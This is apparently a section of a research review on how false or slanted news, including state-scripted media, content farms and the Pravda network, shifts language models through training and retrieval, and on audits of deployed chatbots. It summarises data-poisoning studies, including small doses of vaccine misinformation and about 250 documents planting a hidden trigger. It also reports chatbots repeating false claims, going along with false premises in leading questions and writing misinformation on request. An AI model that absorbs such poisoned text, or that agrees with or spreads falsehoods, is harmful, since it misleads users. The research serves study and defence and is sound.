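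Besides expected calibration error, the researchers used two measures that would be useful for studying rewritten news. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that gives every answer the same confidence has an AUROC of only 0.5, even if its calibration error is zero.

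The researchers also taught the models to decline questions. They fine-tuned each model on one part of the training questions and tested it on the rest. Wherever it answered wrongly, they replaced the answer with "I don't know the answer", then trained the model on the corrected set. With copied news, this method would work only if the question writers knew the true answer. If they relied on one of the 40 pages that put the fine in the ferry story at $84,000, they would mark the model's error as correct and train it to repeat the error.

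## Training experiments with false or slanted news

Several teams have trained models on deliberately false or one-sided text. They used government-scripted news, medical misinformation, praise for particular companies, and artificial facts, but none used content-farm articles. The models shifted toward the added claims, sometimes after training on a very small amount of this text. However, the added text usually promoted one message, whereas careless rewriting introduces different errors into many stories.

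### Government-scripted news

Waight and colleagues, who matched 1.64% of an open Chinese corpus to state-coordinated media, also tested what such text does to a model. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies of the model trained on three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
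- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- random web pages of similar length, excluding state-coordinated text

Each copy was trained on 64,000 documents, and the team saved a version after every 6,400. The team then gave every version the same training in following English instructions, so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had received only the instruction training, and judged which was more favorable to the Chinese government. If the documents made no difference, each model's answers would be judged more favorable about half the time.

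After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made its answers more favorable, but to a lesser extent.

Without those two controls, the result would be hard to interpret. Chinese web text may be more favorable to China than English text is, so a model trained on little Chinese could become more favorable after training on any more of it. The random web pages measure that effect. The matched articles cover similar topics in the same years, so they rule out topic and date as explanations. The remaining gap probably comes from the slant of the scripted articles or their uniform wording. It understates the influence of state media as a whole, since the matched articles also came from outlets under state control.

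Researchers could use a similar design to study rewritten news, training one copy of a model on original reports and another on rewrites of the same reports. Differences in subject or date could not then explain the result.

This experiment measured how favorable the answers were to China, not how accurate they were. An answer that praises China's high-speed railways can be both favorable and true. The main test also recorded which answer was more favorable but not by how much, though some of the changes were large. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered that it is, while the model trained on scripted news answered that it is not and described China as a democratic country.

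The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems share many characters with simplified Chinese. Waight and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. However, this stage of training used only the added documents and came after the rest of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues warn that recent text probably influences a model more than earlier text. The experiment shows that scripted news can slant a model, but not how much the same articles would slant it if they were scattered through a full corpus.

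### Medical misinformation at a very small dose

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of false text in a study published in Nature Medicine. They put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a main finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

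For the same share of misinformation, TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure includes mistakes that a model trained on clean data would also have made, whereas the 4.8% is an increase. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, it is fairly modest, since a model that had produced harmful content 10% of the time would do so about 10.5% of the time. With larger shares of misinformation, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

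The most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not detect which models had trained on misinformation, according to NYU Langone, the medical center where the team's Dr. Oermann works. One likely reason is that a broad medical exam has few questions on any one subject, so a model can pick up falsehoods about vaccines and keep nearly the same score. Experiments in which removing newspapers left general benchmark scores unchanged are therefore less reassuring, because a benchmark that misses deliberate misinformation about vaccines would probably also miss a wrong figure for a ferry fine.

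The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. News is harder to check this way because no established database contains the outcome of an event that one reporter covered yesterday.

### Slanted text before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues measured how the effect of slanted text changes with its share of the training data and with model size. They trained five models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short passages favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. These passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and a model of each size trained without them served as the control.

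The team wrote 60 passages for each of three pairs of companies, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. In the test, a model assigned probabilities to two answers to a question, identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer favoring the promoted company. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

Each model was then tuned to follow instructions, using ordinary examples with no slanted text. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above the clean model of the same size.

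| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect leveled off quickly. In the largest model, raising the dose from 0.001% to 0.01% added 7.5 points, but raising it again to 0.1% added only 0.3.

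At the lowest dose, larger models appear more susceptible, but their training also included more copies of each slanted passage. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so when slanted text made up the same share of the training data, the largest model received 20 times as many slanted tokens as the smallest. If the passages averaged 37.5 words, as in the team's filtering test, the smallest model was trained on each one about 13 times and the largest about 260 times. The extra repetition could explain much of the difference between 3.0 and 11.2 points.

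Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. When the passages were laid out like a chat, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the passages had no chat labels, which makes them more like ordinary web pages, the largest model scored 18.2 points above its clean counterpart before tuning and 0.3 points below it afterwards. Each score rests on only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence either way.

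The slant in Waight and colleagues' models survived instruction training, even though those models were ten times as large as Graf's largest. Their models had just been trained on thousands of similar documents, and the instructions were in English while the test questions were in Chinese. Graf's slanted passages were a tiny part of a long training run, which is closer to what a web corpus would contain. This suggests that ordinary tuning might hide or remove some slants. But the outcome was again a preference rather than a factual error. Tuning on chat and safety examples may make a model more even-handed about Boeing and Airbus without correcting a false date or sum.

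### How far models learn to trust some sources more

A model would be less vulnerable if it learned to discount unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that this can happen in ordinary training. They took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced most of the names with random strings, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers that used these strings. Separate statements, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", linked the strings to real people.

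Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood for two sources. Statements from the reliable source always agreed with the questions and answers, and those from the unreliable source never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new people, all of them correct, without any questions or answers. The model later answered questions better about the people whose statements had carried the reliable source's tag. It had learned to take in more from that source, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this.

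The differences were small but consistent over 20 runs. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, so it could be stronger in today's much larger models. When the researchers asked directly for a person's name, however, the model did better on statements from a source it had never seen than on those from the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

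Learning which sources to trust could also make some errors more harmful. In another version, the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. A model could absorb a respected newspaper's mistakes in the same way.

Real web pages rarely carry such clear tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which describes a benchmark for media literacy in language models, notes that models therefore must tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

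Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested how writing style affects which of two conflicting claims a model favors. They wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 fictional people, each set in a different style. After fine-tuning on both, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the social-media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9%. It favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. With no preference, these figures would be about 50%. Pythia 6.9B favored newspaper style over social media more strongly, in 77.3% of comparisons.

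A crude spinner's output might therefore influence a model less than the original article would, although the experiment tested misspellings, not wrong synonyms. A chatbot's fluent rewrite would probably influence the model at least as much as the original.

The same researchers then looked for the cause of these preferences. They attributed conflicting facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and added unattributed text that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to prefer the better-supported group, even on facts for which it had seen no supporting text. When the support was equal, it had almost no preference. Giving novels nine times as much support as newspapers reversed the usual preference for newspaper style.

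Content farms that rewrite each other's articles will agree very often, so a model that treats agreement as a sign of reliability could learn to rely on them. A farm that mostly rewrites accurate news would also agree with the rest of the corpus, so a model might then treat the farm's occasional invented claims as true.

Source labels might help a model notice such patterns. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each page's web address in front of its text. Tests with scrambled addresses helped show that the labels work mainly by grouping pages from the same source. This grouping would let a model learn about each site separately, but it would not reveal that several sites had copied one report.

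### One consistent falsehood or many scattered errors

The false articles about vaccines and the passages about Boeing each repeated a message. Careless rewriting instead introduces unrelated errors, such as the wrong fine in one story, the wrong sex for an inspector in another and the wrong date in a third. Krestnikov's math experiments suggest that models handle repeated errors very differently from unrelated ones.

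In one test, the training data contained one correct solution and four different random errors for each problem. A model that only matched frequencies would give each of the five answers a probability of 20%. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36%, which leaves at most 16% on average for each error. When the errors all followed one false rule instead, the correct answer usually lost, even though the proportion of false text was the same.

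He also found some evidence of this with real text. He replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version of new paragraphs only 46% to 49% of the time. Both versions were consistent, and nothing in the training data showed which one was true.

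Errors that vary can also be harmful if they vary predictably. In a test with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the wrong answers varied from problem to problem. The correct answer received 55% to 57% of the probability when the wrong answers were random, but only 43% to 45% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. That drop may partly reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than belief in the false one, since the correct answer still usually received more probability than the wrong answer the rule selected. Translation software could produce such predictable errors if it always made certain job titles masculine.

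Scattered errors are still dangerous when the corpus contains no correct version, which could happen if the original outlet blocks crawlers. No experiment here tested that situation. In Krestnikov's main tests, the correct answer was always present.

### How the doses compare with real shares

In these experiments, false or slanted text makes up anywhere from 0.001% to 100% of the text in a training stage. Some real sources of slanted news fall within that range. Bergmanis and colleagues report that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to influence language models than to reach human readers. If all of those articles had survived into Dolma 3, they would make up about 0.04% of the 9.7 billion documents left after filtering and deduplication. The true share must be much lower, partly because many of the articles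 are not in English.

| Text | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news in Waight's experiment | 100% | Documents in the extra training stage |
| Slanted passages in Graf's experiment | 0.001% to 0.1% | Training tokens |
| Vaccine misinformation in Alber's experiment | 0.001% | Training tokens |
| Text matching Chinese state-coordinated media | 1.64% | Documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX |
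| Pages from government-controlled outlets | About 0.18% | English FineWeb pages from 2025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.067% | Documents in Dolma 3 |
| Pravda network's 2024 articles, if all survived | About 0.04% | Documents in Dolma 3 |

The shares found in audits are mostly larger than the smallest doses used in experiments, but the text they measure covers many subjects and much of it is accurate. Alber's 0.001% dose was all false and all about vaccines. If 0.1% of a corpus concerned vaccines, that dose would be about 1% of the text on the subject. As in the Chinese audit, the share of text on a subject is probably a better guide to the effect than the share of the whole corpus.

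A typical content-farm error makes up a far smaller share of the training data than any of these doses. If 50 sites repeat the wrong ferry fine in articles of 500 tokens each, they produce 25,000 tokens. A dose of 0.001% of the 6-trillion-token Dolma 3 training mix would be 60 million tokens, or 2,400 times as many.

The comparison changes if the number of false pages matters more than their share. Graf and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a model a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off an unwanted behavior, regardless of the size of the model or its corpus. Fifty false ferry stories are not very far from that number. A hidden trigger is easier to teach than most false news, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. A great deal of accurate text contradicts false claims about vaccines, but a false claim about an obscure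 fine may be contradicted by only one original report, or by none. A small number of copies is therefore probably most dangerous when the story is obscure, but no team has yet tested this with news.

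## What audits of deployed chatbots show

Other researchers have put questions to finished chatbots and counted the false or slanted answers. Their audits cover the systems people actually use, but a wrong answer from such a system can have several causes. Suppose a chatbot gives the fine in the ferry story as $84,000 instead of $48,000. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The pretraining corpus contained many copies of the wrong figure.
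- The chatbot searched the web before answering and retrieved a page with the wrong figure.
- Post-training taught the chatbot to give an answer even when it has little to go on.
- The user asked why the company had to pay $84,000, and the chatbot went along with the figure.

Most audits of deployed chatbots are weak evidence about training data because they rule out few of the other explanations for their findings.

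### Chinese state media in commercial models

Waight and colleagues came closest to isolating the role of training. They had found state-coordinated media in an open corpus, and they checked whether commercial models had trained on it too. Because the companies do not publish their corpora, the researchers tested what the models could recite. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 most typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. They counted a phrase as memorized if the edit distance between the model's ending and the real one (roughly the share of characters that differ) was below 0.4.

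Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases, although the state phrases were less predictable by a standard statistical measure. Leading questions and later tuning are unlikely to produce the wording of a Chinese newspaper, so the completions are good evidence that the phrases were in the training text. Many sites repeat official phrases, so the completions do not show which pages the phrases came from. They also do not show that the phrases influenced the models' other answers.

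To look for such an influence, the team asked the same political questions in Chinese and English. A model draws more on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese, so state media should affect those answers more. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language so that they could not tell which was which. On average, 75.3% of them judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government or leaders. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

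Other models showed the same pattern when a language model judged the answers. The Chinese answer was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The team took 822 of these from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

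Both versions of a question are equally leading, so the wording cannot easily explain the gap, but other factors might. Chinese web text might be more favorable to China even without government scripts, and censorship removes criticism that would balance it. Post-training might also affect answers in English more than answers in Chinese.

### Comparing countries and newer models

Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, where government control of the media should affect much of the text in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, in the local language and in English.

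The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers favored its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similarly favorable, or the local-language ones were slightly less so. The pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish for comparison instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so answers in those languages are not more flattering about every government.

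This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" but argue that media control best explains the results of all six of their studies. Their experiment in which scripted news slanted a Llama model supports this. None of the six studies measured whether the answers were true.

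The team has since repeated the main audits on newer models. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every newer model still gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favorable in both languages, which shows a limit of the method, since a model with the same slant in every language would show no gap.

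Messing also found that the newer models completed far more of the state phrases, though part of that increase could come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion site, the newer models received different instructions and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), an independent study, also found differences between languages. Recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The score is average agreement with ten pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with ten pro-Ukrainian ones, and can range from −100 to 100. It was negative, meaning more pro-Ukrainian than pro-Russian, in every language, including Ukrainian (−70), Russian (−45) and Sango, a language of the Central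 African Republic (−27). Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian scores tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.71).

Propaganda in the training text could produce this pattern, but so could sincere public opinion in each country. Weak language skills might also contribute, since a model that understands little Sango might rate every statement near the middle, which would move the score toward zero and look like a shift toward Russia. Chupilkin did not trace any narrative to training data, and notes that doing so would require examining the texts and testing how changes to them affect the model's answers.

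Kamińska and Klynina (*Friend or Foe?*, 2026) compared four open models that different groups had adapted from the same base model for different language communities. They asked the models about ten disputed wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The mix of training text, the languages covered and the format of the prompt affected the answers more than which community a model was meant for. Audits that compare unrelated commercial models cannot separate these factors, since the models differ in all of them.

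### The dispute over the Pravda network

The pro-Russian Pravda network resembles a content farm more closely than a national media system does. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, mass-translates it into dozens of languages, and does no original reporting. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) put its output at 6.3 million articles in 2025. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), Wikipedia articles also cite Pravda sites, which could give the network's claims another route into training data.

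Few people read these sites directly. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard regards the network as a case of LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots learn or retrieve them.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and made a request intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in a third of their answers. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, and it had never been available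 in Ukraine.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, that chatbots cite the network mainly because of data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. They wrote or adapted 13 questions and asked four chatbots each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

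| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, each asked 32 times |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 34% | 5% |
| Answers with links to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

Both audits found that chatbots sometimes retrieve and link to the network's pages. They disagree much more about how often the chatbots then repeat the false claims, a rate that depends heavily on the questions asked and how the answers are scored.

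Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, rather than why he had. According to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), that question produced no links to Pravda sites. The wording may not be the only reason. They ran their test in late April, weeks after NewsGuard had publicly debunked the claim, so a search could have turned up the correction.

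The audit's main evidence for data voids is that only questions about narrower claims led to Pravda links. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known false claims that major outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them contained such a link. The other ten questions drew 320 answers, of which 34 did. In most of these 34, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". Only four used the links to support a false claim.

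This pattern shows that the supply of reliable pages matters, but it does not rule out deliberate manipulation. Flooding the web would work best where there is little else to find, so an article in Lawfare treats data voids and grooming as overlapping causes. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material on every subject and does not seem to target gaps. Their argument is about the operators' intentions, and a false answer is just as bad for the user if the operators filled the gap by accident. Publishers that block AI crawlers could widen these gaps.

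A later investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Talking points* by Maristany de las Casas (2025), also looked at data voids. The website Ridl reports that questions about NATO or peace talks produced far more links to pro-Kremlin sources than questions about Ukrainian refugees, and Ridl considers this support for the data-void explanation. However, the major media cover NATO and the peace talks heavily, so the shortage would have to be of news about the particular details in the questions rather than about these topics in general.

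Pravda links also explain few of the false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while almost all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot. In 17 of the 21, the chatbot did not use a Pravda link to support the claim. It could have learned the claim in training, found it on another website or made it up. Gemini was also the least consistent chatbot, and its repeated answers to the same question disagreed 17% of the time. If a model had learned a false claim from many copies in its training data, its answers should be more consistent, but this is only weak evidence against training as the cause.

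NewsGuard deserves credit for testing more chatbots and claims and for including the loaded questions that real users sometimes ask. It published its scoring rules but, according to Alyukov and colleagues, not its full list of prompts. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. Within days of the audit, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence operations (NewsGuard, 2025). Neither audit tested whether Pravda articles had affected any model through training.

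### How prompts and scoring shape the rates

More recent NewsGuard audits are easier to interpret because they report results for each type of prompt. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) tested the free version of Le Chat on ten false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Iranian or Chinese state-aligned sources had spread in March 2026.

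| Type of prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Question that assumes the claim is true | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Request to write the claim up for sharing | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All prompts | 15 of 30 (50%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The headline rate of 50% gives the three types of prompt equal weight, but real use is probably far from an even split. If 90% of real prompts were neutral and the other two types made up 5% each, the English rate would be 16%. That figure would be very uncertain, because there were only ten prompts of each type.

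The three types of prompt also measure different things. When Blachez asked for a breaking news story saying that Iran had shot down an American F-15, Le Chat wrote one. A model could do that even if it had the correct account, which is that Kuwait's defenses hit the plane by mistake. The result shows that Le Chat's safeguards are weak, but not that its training data contained the claim. Questions that assume a falsehood partly measure how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. Neutral questions test factual accuracy best, and Le Chat answered nine out of ten of them without repeating the false claim.

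The audit's timing makes retrieval a more likely cause than pretraining. NewsGuard ran it in April, weeks after the claims appeared, and the free version of Le Chat can search the web. Le Chat cited an article from a Pravda site to support a story about typhus on a French aircraft carrier. It also confirmed a claim that Germany's chancellor had bought a "doomsday plane", citing a fake news site registered one day before it published the story.

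Marchl and colleagues found lower rates for the free version of Anthropic's Claude in late April 2026. On ten pro-Kremlin claims, Claude gave false answers to three of 20 neutral or leading prompts and two of ten malicious ones. It cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three false answers to neutral or leading prompts. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of its answers to similar prompts. If that rate had not changed, the chance of Claude citing them in three or more of 20 answers would be about 4%. An increase is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and the newer claims may have been harder.

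Chatbots can also misread what they retrieve. Claude confirmed a false claim that 450 Ukrainians were dying each month while trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid military service. It cited two pages, one from Pravda and one from the Russian broadcaster RT. The RT page put the total number of deaths at 45, which was accurate at the time.

Scoring also makes a large difference. According to NewsGuard's list of reports, it reported in August 2026 that seven Chinese chatbots had failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time. A chatbot that declines to answer also fails to debunk a claim, so by that standard the ten chatbots in the 2025 Pravda audit failed 52% of the time, repeating the claims in 34% of their answers and giving no useful response in 18%. The two audits used different claims, so the similar totals do not mean that the chatbots are equally reliable. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly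 AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

NewsGuard's scoring also discards information about calibration. It counts an answer as misinformation whether the chatbot repeats a false claim as fact or with a warning, although the warning expresses less confidence. Recording the two separately would show whether chatbots are less certain when they are wrong.

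### Changing the answers through retrieval alone

Li and colleagues showed that retrieved news can change a model's answers without any change to its training. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim them. The models answered from memory, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from WorldStateMedia, a dataset of state media.

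In one version of the test, a model received only articles from the country whose language the question used. For example, a Russian-language question about Crimea came with articles from Russian outlets. In the other version, the model received articles from all the countries that claim the territory.

Retrieving Wikipedia articles made the models' English answers agree with Wikipedia more often in seven of eight combinations of model and setup. State media articles reduced agreement in eight of 16 combinations, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Li and colleagues treat agreement with Wikipedia as a measure of accuracy. This favors Wikipedia retrieval, because it gives the models the same source their answers are checked against.

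Their measure of bias avoids part of this problem. It compares how often answers agree with Wikipedia when written in the language of the country that controls a territory and when written in the other claimants' languages. When Llama and Command-R, another open model, were given only one country's English-language state media, the gap exceeded 100%, meaning that answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other languages. Articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles, written for foreign readers, may be more one-sided, or that the models may be more likely to adopt slanted claims in English.

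Giving models articles from all sides made their answers more consistent across languages and reduced bias in every model. It also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so by this measure balanced sources did not make the answers more accurate.

These models are old, and a commercial search engine would normally return a wider mix of pages than state media alone, so the experiment does not establish how often retrieval shifts answers in ordinary use. But because it shows that retrieval can shift them, a slanted or false answer from a chatbot with web search is weak evidence about the chatbot's training data.

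### Checks that would narrow the cause

Audits of commercial chatbots can show that particular text was in the training data, for example when a chatbot completes phrases from it. They can also show that answers vary with the language of the question in the way expected from slanted training text. They cannot show how much of a given false answer comes from rewritten news in the training data.

The simplest improvement to these audits would be to ask the same neutral questions with and without web search and compare each pair of answers. A false answer that disappears without search probably came from a retrieved page, while one that remains must have another cause. The auditor would need to count refusals separately, because a chatbot without search may decline to discuss recent events. Euronews (2025) reports that Mistral has attributed some of Le Chat's errors to differences between assistants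 with and without web search. The French armed forces use a customized version of Le Chat that cannot access the internet, but NewsGuard did not test it.

If a false claim first appeared after a model's training data ends, the model cannot have learned it in training. For older claims, testing both the base model and the finished chatbot would show what post-training changed. This matters because instruction tuning removed most of the slant in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

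Open corpora allow a more direct check, because anyone can search Dolma 3 for a claim that an Olmo 3 model repeats. If the claim does not appear there in any wording, the model did not learn it from pretraining on that corpus. If it does appear, researchers would still have to train a comparison model without the pages that contain it to show that those pages caused the answer. Bergmanis and colleagues excluded the Pravda network's sites from TildeOpen's training data, but they do not describe an otherwise identical model trained with those sites included, which such a comparison would need.

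It is harder to trace a model's answer to rewritten documents, because searches for matching wording miss most of them. Distinctive errors could help. Suppose the original ferry report gave the correct fine and one rewriter changed it to $84,000. Every page with the wrong figure would probably come from that rewrite. An auditor could collect several hundred such errors, each absent from the original report, and ask a model about them in neutral terms with retrieval switched off. If the model gave the rewriters' versions more often than other equally plausible wrong answers, it probably learned them from the rewrites. Nobody appears to have run this audit.
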